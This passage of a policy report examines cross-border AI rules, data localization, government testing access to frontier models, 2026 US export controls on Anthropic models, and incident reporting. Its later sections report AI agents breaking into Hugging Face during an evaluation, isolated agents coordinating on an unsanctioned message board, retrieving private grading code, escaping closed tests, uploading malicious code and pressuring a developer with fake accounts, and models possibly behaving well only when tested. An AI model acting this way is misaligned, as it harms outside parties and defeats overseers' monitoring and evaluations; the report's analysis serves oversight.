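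Training is harder to split by territory, though how hard depends on what the rule protects. In 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. X could comply by removing those posts, keep training on Americans' posts, and sell the same model everywhere. Rules about whose data a company uses are therefore easy to limit to one territory. But a rule requiring developers to remove instructions for making pathogens from their training data protects people from what the model can do, so complying only for Europe would take a second training run.

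Even then, the developer will weigh the cost. Take some made-up figures for the three terms of the formula.

| Rule | Cost of a second version, D + I | Loss from applying the rule worldwide, V | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that annoys some customers | $2 million | $20 million | Local version |
| Cleaner training data, slight loss of ability | $300 million | $20 million | One version |
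| Training limits that make the model much worse | $300 million | $2 billion | Local version |

The bottom row matters most for safety. Even a rule that is hard to follow in only one market won't spread if it costs so much that a second training run becomes worthwhile. The developer might also decide not to release the model in the strict market, as Meta did with its vision models. Other countries can therefore count on the Brussels effect for cheap precautions in training, but much less for expensive ones.

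A company that stores copies of a model's weights in data centers in several countries could easily guard some less well than others. But it has little reason to, since a thief needs only one copy and will go for the least protected. For the same reason, a regulator who requires a developer to protect a model's weights must also care about copies abroad.

A company can write different safety frameworks for different jurisdictions, even though the frameworks look uniform. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53, separate from its voluntary policy. A company can limit its legal framework to what a state requires while promising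 more, or less, elsewhere. The tests behind these documents are harder to vary by market, since their results hold everywhere.

Publication is similar, since anyone can read a report that a company posts online for European regulators. Getting companies to publish anything useful is harder. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that most providers named well-known collections of web pages as training data without saying which version they used, and none listed the websites it had crawled.

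| Measure | Where the developer makes the change | Can it differ by country? |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | On the finished service | Easily |
| Trained refusals | In fine-tuning | Yes, with a second version; others can remove them from open-weight models |
| Leaving out some residents' data | Before training | Yes, with a single model |
| Leaving out dangerous material | Before training | Only with a second training run |
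| Weight security | In data centers and offices | Yes, but a weak site endangers every copy |
| Safety framework | In company policy | The text can; the test results behind it cannot |
| Release date | At launch | Easily |

### Why frontier rules resemble one another

Frontier AI laws in different places share much of their content. CSIS attributes this to people and groups who worked on several of the laws, rather than to the strictest law spreading. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of the group that wrote the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and also co-wrote the California report that preceded SB 53. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, and some of the civil society organizations active on both sides of the Atlantic received money from the same philanthropists.

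The timing supports CSIS's view. According to METR, companies began publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, nine months before the AI Act became law and almost two years before the Code of Practice was finished. The AI Act is very unlikely to have caused these policies, although companies already knew that some regulation was coming. US policy also influenced the EU, whose negotiators used the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order as a benchmark.

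Shared authorship and a Brussels effect can exist together, but shared authorship makes a Brussels effect hard to detect. When a law requires only what companies already do everywhere, there is no stricter rule to spread and no reason to build a local version. The stricter parts of the EU regime, such as its lower computing threshold and its coverage of large-scale manipulation, would be a better test. If a developer tested a smaller model for manipulation because the EU requires it, and then changed the version it sells in America, that would be a Brussels effect. No company has publicly documented such a case, though companies would have little reason to advertise one.

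California's governor's office has recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement. The cap would be a different kind of test, because a developer could not comply with it for Californian customers alone. The developer would have to accept the cap for all its models or move the research to a company that California's law does not reach.

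## What data localization did to security

Data localization laws require companies to store or process data inside a country. Governments often justify these laws on security grounds, and many have been in force for years, so they are a useful test of what happens to security when information cannot move freely across borders.

### From a copy at home to a ban on transfers

The OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) sorts data localization laws by how freely data can leave the country.

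| Form | Example | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| A copy at home | UK Companies Act 2006, on accounting records | Storage and processing abroad, if a copy stays in the UK |
| Storage and processing at home, with set exceptions | Australia's law on electronic health records | Access from abroad when the patient or a registered healthcare provider needs it |
| No transfer abroad, or only with special permission | India's rule on payment data | Storage in India only |

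The categories overlap. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in China but lets them send it abroad after a security assessment. Del Giovane and colleagues still put the law in the strictest group because its terms are broad and ambiguous.

The OECD paper counted 96 data localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, about half of them adopted since 2015. More than two-thirds were in the strictest group, which made up 91 percent of measures outside the OECD and 35 percent inside it. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that opposes localization, counted 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. ITIF's total is higher mainly because it includes rules that make transfers so difficult that companies keep data at home, while the OECD paper counts only explicit requirements.

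Some governments have loosened their localization rules. Until 2015, Denmark required companies to keep their accounting records in the country. It now lets them store the records anywhere, as long as the authorities can get access at any time. By 2022 there were 12 such access rules, most of them in OECD countries.

### Thirteen of fourteen security controls

The most systematic study of the security effects is *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, by Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) of Georgia Tech. They reviewed earlier research and about 200 comments that companies and others had sent to European regulators about data transfers. They then examined how a legal ban on sending personal data abroad would affect each of the 14 categories of control in the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard for protecting an organization's information. The categories range from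 access control to dealings with suppliers. EU law defines personal data broadly enough to include user names, device identifiers and internet addresses, which security teams use all the time.

They concluded that localization would impair 13 of the 14 controls. The exception was physical security, because guards and locks are local anyway.

Monitoring is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose a company operates in Europe, India and the United States and runs its security from the United States. If Europe bans data transfers abroad, the American team can no longer see European logs. The company could move its security team to Europe and send all its logs there. But if India then bans transfers too, no office can see both the European and the Indian logs, and an intruder who moves between the two networks leaves only part of the trail in each. Localization can also keep a company's best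 experts from responding to an attack in another country, and prevent it from storing backups far enough away to survive a local disaster.

The count of 13 shows how many kinds of security work localization affects, but not how much damage it does. It gives a serious problem the same weight as a minor one, such as a foreign manager being unable to check which local employees have finished their security training. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reasoned about a complete ban and did not observe companies under one, and many real laws have exceptions. They suggest an exception that would let a company consult its experts abroad when local staff cannot solve a problem. Microsoft, which sells cloud services across borders, helped fund the research. *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis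 to the methods that attackers and defenders use.

### How investigators lost the domain records

A European privacy rule provides practical evidence because it cut security staff off from data they had relied on. It was not a localization law, since it closed records to investigators everywhere, including in Europe.

Until 2018, anyone could use public records known as WHOIS to look up who had registered an internet domain. Criminals often buy domains in batches of hundreds or thousands. Even a false email address or phone number can expose the rest of a batch if it appears in several records. In May 2018, a week before the GDPR took effect, ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, told the companies that keep these records to hide personal details.

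Lu, Liu and colleagues, in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, analyzed 1.2 billion domain registration records from 2018 and 2019. More than 85 percent of the large record-keepers had hidden the details of European registrants. More than 60 percent had also hidden those of registrants outside Europe, which the GDPR did not require. ICANN staff and registrars, the companies that sell domain names, told the researchers that vague instructions and short notice had pushed many firms to hide everything to be safe. Of 51 security papers the researchers checked that had used the records, 69 percent needed fields that were now hidden.

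Two industry groups that fight online abuse surveyed investigators in 2018 and again in 2021. *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) reports the second survey and compares it with the first.

| Survey answer | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Their ability to identify who is behind an attack is impaired | 73% | 89% |
| Requests for hidden records take more than seven days | 36% | 61% |
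| The new system works as it is | 6% | 2% |

In 2021, 71 percent of respondents said that responding to threats now took longer than was acceptable, and about two-thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains. After the first survey, M3AAWG (2018), one of the two groups, wrote that work that had often taken hours or a day now took days or longer.

These answers probably overstate the damage. Only 277 of an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people invited replied, and those who had lost the most had the most reason to reply. APWG and M3AAWG were also pressing ICANN to reopen the records. Neylon (2018), in *APWG & M3AAWG Survey on Whois Challenges in InfoSec*, noted that it was unclear how their requests fitted with EU privacy law. About 80 percent of respondents who could judge had seen malicious activity increase, but Weissinger and colleagues could not tell whether the hidden records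 or a general rise in cybercrime was responsible. The survey is fairly good evidence that investigations slowed, but weak evidence that crime increased as a result.

Restoring access to hidden domain records has been slow. ICANN ran a trial of a central system for requesting them from November 2023 to November 2025 (ICANN, 2026). *Huge registrars flee from RDRS* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ten registrars left the voluntary trial in June 2025, and that its 11,360 users had made only about 167 requests a month. Some registrars have become more helpful. OpenSRS, a wholesale domain seller, granted 80 percent of the 118 requests it received in the first quarter of 2026, its highest rate so far (OpenSRS, 2026). But individual requests cannot replace searching millions of records for domains bought by the same criminal.

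### Costs, breaches and a war

The best-known cost figures come from a 2022 survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, which 85 businesses in 32 countries completed. On average, they expected a duty to keep a local copy to raise their data management costs by about 16 percent, and a ban on transfers to raise them by about 55 percent. About 40 of those 55 percentage points come from the 8 percent of businesses that said a ban would end their international operations, because the researchers assumed a 500 percent cost increase for each of them (0.08 × 500 = 40).

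About 70 percent of the businesses doubted that local storage improves data security or were unsure. Payment and cloud companies told the OECD researchers that localization makes it harder to share "threat data", the technical details that identify an attack. These are opinions from companies that bear the cost of the laws. None of this research compares breach rates with and without localization, so the size of the effect is unknown.

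Ukraine is a clearer test of how data localization affects resilience. A new law required government agencies to keep their data on servers inside the country, which left every copy of the state's records within range of Russian missiles. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the government allowed agencies to store their records abroad, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped move government systems to the cloud.

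### Surveillance, dependence and legal remedies

Supporters of localization want to protect data from foreign spies and courts. Local storage helps less than they hope if a foreign company runs the servers. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. Using a domestic company blocks that legal route, and keeping the servers at home prevents foreign governments from seizing them. Neither stops hacking, and American law restricts US intelligence agencies less when they collect data abroad than when they collect it at home.

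A second aim of data localization is to depend less on one foreign provider, which became more urgent in June 2026, when foreign users were cut off from two Anthropic models. If a provider leaves, local storage preserves the data but not the service. Localization can also reduce the choice of providers. Businesses told the OECD researchers that they might leave smaller markets or invest less there.

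Localization works best for enforcing local law, because police or tax inspectors can seize a server in their own country without waiting for a foreign government to help. But Denmark decided that guaranteed access was enough for ordinary business records. A duty to give access is weaker when a company has no staff or assets in the country.

### Usage logs and threat reports

This evidence has little bearing on most frontier AI laws. Localization laws mainly concern personal data, while frontier risk comes from what a model can do, wherever its users' data is stored. The frontier laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to store their data or models locally, so the finding about 13 of 14 controls is not an argument against them. It is relevant to governments that keep within their borders the information developers use to catch misuse, or that want models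 hosted there.

Developers keep logs of what users ask their models, partly to catch misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organizations worldwide. Developers' logs contain personal data, so existing localization laws can apply to them directly.

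Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer investigates whenever it sees at least 100 related suspicious requests. An attacker sends 30 from each of four countries. With a single global log, the developer sees 120 and investigates. With four national logs that cannot be combined, it sees only 30 in each and does not investigate.

Developers could analyze logs within each country and share only warnings about accounts. But linking accounts across countries often requires payment details or internet addresses, which the law requires them to keep in the country. Some methods can compare encrypted records without revealing their contents, though Swire and Kennedy-Mayo say few organizations use them yet.

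A developer may also keep no logs. When OpenAI began offering European processing for its API in February 2025, it said it would not store those customers' requests and responses. Automatic filters can still work in real time, but investigators cannot review the requests and responses after an attack. This was a commercial option, not a legal requirement, but it shows how promises about data can remove evidence of misuse.

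In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Data rules are less likely to disrupt this kind of sharing, because a company can describe an attack without naming anyone. But the details that let another company find the same attacker in its own systems are often personal data. When privacy rules were vague about such details in domain records, most large record-keepers hid more than the law required. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by listing the identifiers that companies may share for security.

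### Model weights in national data centers

Governments increasingly want frontier models to run within their borders. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service that would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector from German data centers, using Microsoft technology. Google sells a version of Gemini that governments can run in their own facilities, disconnected from the internet.

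The security terms of these deals are only partly public. The German announcement emphasized control over the agencies' data. Google says its version runs on hardware that keeps the model encrypted even while in use. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both meet security and reporting requirements. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have gone further by requiring licenses to send the weights of the most capable closed models to much of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

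Hosting model weights in many countries is riskier than localizing personal data in one respect, because each site holds a complete copy. If a company splits its customers' records among data centers in ten countries, a thief who breaks into one gets about a tenth of them, but a thief who breaks into one of ten sites hosting a model gets the whole model. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each site has a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, independent of the others, ten sites have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one theft. If one of them is careless and has a 5 percent chance, the total rises to 13.2 percent. A stolen frontier model could help attackers anywhere, without its developer's safeguards.

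Developers already run their models from many data centers, so one more adds little risk if it is as well guarded as the others. RAND, an American research organization, advised developers in 2024 to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems.

A national site also gives the host government physical access to the machines. Encryption in use is meant to protect the weights even then, but in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from several leading systems for this kind of encryption.

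Hosting a foreign model locally creates a conflict between independence and security. If the developer controls the keys, the developer or its government can cut the country off. If the host country controls the keys, it can keep using the model after a cut-off, but its own officials, or anyone who breaks into the site, could copy the weights. A government that mainly fears losing access can avoid the problem by hosting an open-weight model, which creates no new risk of theft but would be some months behind the best closed models.

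## Access to models and incident reports across borders

In 2026, governments struggled to get access to frontier models for testing, and sometimes to find out what those models had done. The best cases to study are Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, for who gets to examine a dangerous model, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for incident reports.

### Testing Mythos before the export controls

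Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave 12 American technology companies and 40 other organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software first.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access to the model and published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated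 network had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one.

Other European governments learned far less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico questioned officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company, and the European Commission did not say whether its AI Office had access.

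AISI gave Britain an advantage without having any legal powers. It had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and permission to pay above normal government rates, and it had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire specialists. The AI Act did not help the office in April either. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. The Commission's enforcement powers were still four months away.

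German and EU officials knew roughly how capable Mythos Preview was because AISI had published its findings, but they could not answer questions that AISI had left open. In AISI's test on a simulated industrial control system, the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the machinery. An agency responsible for power stations would want to know what happens after that point, and would need access to the model to find out.

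AISI estimated in November 2025 that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It kept testing, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

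In May OpenAI offered the Commission direct access to a model, while Anthropic's talks with the Commission had not reached that stage, according to TechStory. That month 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, asking for ENISA to get access to such models. Around 1 June Anthropic agreed in principle to provide access. Chatham House notes that the offer came after weeks of negotiation and that the EU lost it within days.

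### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

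On launch day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote that the British testers had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A universal jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic said three days later that no tester had yet found one, which is compatible with Davies's statement.

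On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If so, the directive removed a model from hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that added little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but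 it also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The directive letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and by that evening the government had offered only verbal evidence. Governments in Europe and Asia had even less information when deciding whether to warn their citizens who were using Fable 5.

The legal theory behind the directive could outlast the episode. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Evaluators commonly use models remotely, without receiving the weights,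 so the older view would have let foreign evaluators continue their work. Under the new view, any foreign government might need a U.S. license to test an American model. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which Fortune (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The letter allowed Anthropic to give access to Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

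### Did the directive stop British testing?

The directive covered AISI because it required a license for access by any foreign person anywhere, for any purpose, with no exception for allied governments. The organizations exempted on 26 June were all American. Chatham House describes the curbs as restricting safety institutes outside the United States, but neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions a license for AISI or a loss of access. British testing of the two models probably stopped from 12 to 30 June, though neither side appears to have confirmed it.

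Even if it did stop, AISI missed little of the main evaluation, because it had tested Fable 5 before the launch and the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models. AISI also tested Mythos 5 at some stage. In October XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described an AISI evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being evaluated. Regulators elsewhere would want to know about that disagreement, because good results mean much less if the models behaved well only because they were being tested.

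During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic names no foreign institute that did. If the directive shut AISI out, the more serious loss was that its testers, who had just reported progress toward a universal jailbreak, could not try the repaired version before Anthropic offered it to the public again.

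The EU was worse off, because it had not tested either model. Companies abroad that defend networks against hackers also lost access to Mythos 5 for more than eighteen days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still talking with the US government about access for Glasswing's international partners.

### Who tested what by September

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government early access to powerful models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and both computing power for government testers and technical staff to work beside them. It made no such promises to other governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. In August, TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported, citing CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the administration's approval for the lists of partners that could use their restricted models.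 The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Britain's access to models worsened in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, though comparable American organizations received it. Anthropic gave no reason. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

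Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (described in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American officials had finished reviewing that model by then.

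The June directive was disruptive, but it may have harmed British testers less than an informal request three months later. Unlike an informal request, the directive had a date, a text and a legal basis that a customer could challenge in court. A request also lets the companies say that they chose to comply.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It waited three months for Mythos 5, which came out in June, and Mythos 5.1 had replaced that model by the time ENISA started testing. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release.

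| Period in 2026 | United States | United Kingdom | EU and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Government could test Mythos Preview | AISI tested Mythos Preview and published results | BSI in talks, without testing; AI Office's access unknown |
| Early June | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Anthropic offered access to Mythos |
| 12–30 June | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Needed a license; none reported | Lost the offered access |
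| Early September | American organizations got Mythos 5.1 before launch | Tested GPT-6 Astra before launch, but not Mythos 5.1 | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Reviewed the new models first | Reportedly had to wait for the US review | Reportedly behind the US review too |

The AI Act's enforcement powers began on 2 August, between Anthropic's agreement in June and ENISA's access in September. The Commission has not said whether they made a difference. ENISA got access by agreement, and only the Commission has the power under the Act to demand a model. Neither side has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, which matters because a model with its safeguards removed would give quite different results.

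Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models by six to seven months. If that is right, the delay of three to five months used up about half the time before attackers could download a model similar to Mythos 5. ENISA could still advise European companies once it started testing, but it had much less time to do so.

Letting one government test a model first can be safer, because each additional tester adds a risk that a dangerous capability will leak. If the American review finds a serious flaw, the developer can also fix it before more people learn of it. These reasons support a short delay for allies with good security, but not their exclusion from testing before release, when a developer can most easily act on what they find. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than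 CAISI. If he is right, the developer lost its stronger outside government tester. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, concluded that a British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is not serious.

### Who had to hear about Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) dates the incident to 9–16 July. The agents included the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Most of the frontier AI laws that now require incident reports either did not yet apply or did not cover the incident.

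California's law, SB 53, was in force. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California said the Hugging Face hack did not count. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from one of the law's catastrophic risks. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage on that scale.

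The clause that fits the incident most closely covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. A strict regulator might have called that subverting the developer's controls. But the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and California did not argue that the clause applied.

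New York's 72-hour deadline does not apply until January 2027, and the Illinois duties also start that year. The same incident would probably not have counted under New York's law anyway, because it uses California's definition, so the definition mattered far more here than the length of the deadline.

The EU regime was the exception. The Code of Practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports the AI Act requires. An initial report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The signatory must then report at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

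The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a developer discovered a reportable breach on 16 July.

| Regime | Report goes to | Deadline | Did it apply to Hugging Face? | Due date if discovered on 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol; open to dispute for the unreleased model | 21 July |
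| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, according to the state | 31 July |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 2027 | Not yet in force | 19 July, if in force |
| Illinois | State emergency agency | None before 2027 | Not yet in force | None |
| US federal government | Nobody | None | No frontier reporting law | None |
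| UK | Nobody | None | No frontier reporting law | None |

General laws could also have applied. Under the GDPR, for example, a company that suffers a breach of personal data usually has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. But that duty falls on the breached company, which may know nothing about the model that attacked it.

### When the authorities found out

At a briefing on 31 July, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) also reports that both companies informed EU officials. The Commission did not say when OpenAI told it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. It is also unclear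 whether OpenAI regarded its message as a formal report. By 28 July OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and was adding details, so the Commission knew at most a couple of weeks before the public.

On 31 July, Anthropic announced that, in separate incidents, its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In September it published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet from tests it had believed were closed. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers around the world install software. ENISA began testing that model the next day.

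There is no public sign that officials in California, New York or London heard about the Hugging Face incident before the press reported it. The British and American testing bodies have agreements with OpenAI and may have learned of it privately, but that would have depended on the company's goodwill. The notice the Commission received also depended partly on goodwill, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

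### What each authority asked

The European Commission said on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, that it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It could now question a company's staff and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The European Commission sent formal information requests to AI companies in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, and links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, but confirmed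 recent contacts with both about the cybersecurity risks of their models. It would be surprising if it had left them out. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, stresses that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

The most detailed public account of the attack came from people with no legal powers. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two independent research firms published their own the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the report from one of the firms, METR, found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It also found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

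METR's findings explain why so many agents took part, which neither the Code's deadlines nor SB 53's definitions would have led anyone to ask. METR could investigate this because OpenAI gave it access, but Forlini also lists matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed and that METR could not compel it to disclose. METR published its findings, so they were equally available to regulators in Seoul and Brussels.

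On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The state had no right to an incident report, but it can now use the lawsuit to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI will contest the claim, so any answers may arrive well after its models have changed. Still, the Commission can make a company change its practices and a court can decide whether the company was to blame, and neither could easily do what the other does.

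### Blind spots and second chances

Germany could not test a model in April that Britain had already examined, and in September Britain lost access to a model that American organizations had. Critics of the patchwork can cite both cases, but common rules alone would not have prevented them. If the United States, Britain and the EU had all passed the same frontier law, the Commerce Department could still have used its export powers on 12 June. Access was restricted because the United States has authority over the companies that make most of the leading models and decided to put its own review first. A shared minimum would help only if it gave other countries' evaluators a right of access, which Washington would have to accept.

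The Hugging Face case is more favorable to the patchwork. If California's law had been the only frontier law in the world, no regulator would have had a right to a report. The EU's broader definition of a serious incident filled that gap, at least for released models. Defenders of having several regimes hope for this kind of backup, and it worked here because the EU's definition differed from California's. New York's law added nothing because it copied California's definition.

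The insurance was incomplete, because regulators do not automatically learn what their counterparts know. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect companies' confidential information, though it may share some of it with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. If OpenAI had sent the Commission a full account on 21 July, the Commission could not simply have forwarded it to California's officials, even though OpenAI is based there. New York and Illinois will each receive their own reports from 2027. Regulators that cannot exchange reports will have trouble noticing similar accidents at several companies.

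Answering several authorities at once also takes up staff time, and the Hugging Face case was busy enough to test that complaint. Between July and November, OpenAI dealt with the Commission, METR and another research firm, and then California's lawyers. Nobody has published evidence that this slowed its repairs. The Commission's formal requests came more than a month after the break-in and the lawsuit four months after, so neither can have distracted staff in the first days. The EU Code's five-day report could have, but it was the only report with a legal deadline that was likely to apply.

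Incidents inside a developer's own systems are harder for any of these regimes to detect. On 19 July, according to an account by OpenAI that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Unlike the agents' attack on Hugging Face, this incident had no victim outside the company that could raise the alarm. The Commission or California would hear of such an incident only if OpenAI noticed it, decided that it met a legal definition and reported it, or if an employee reported it.

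## Duplicated evaluations: wasted effort or a second opinion?

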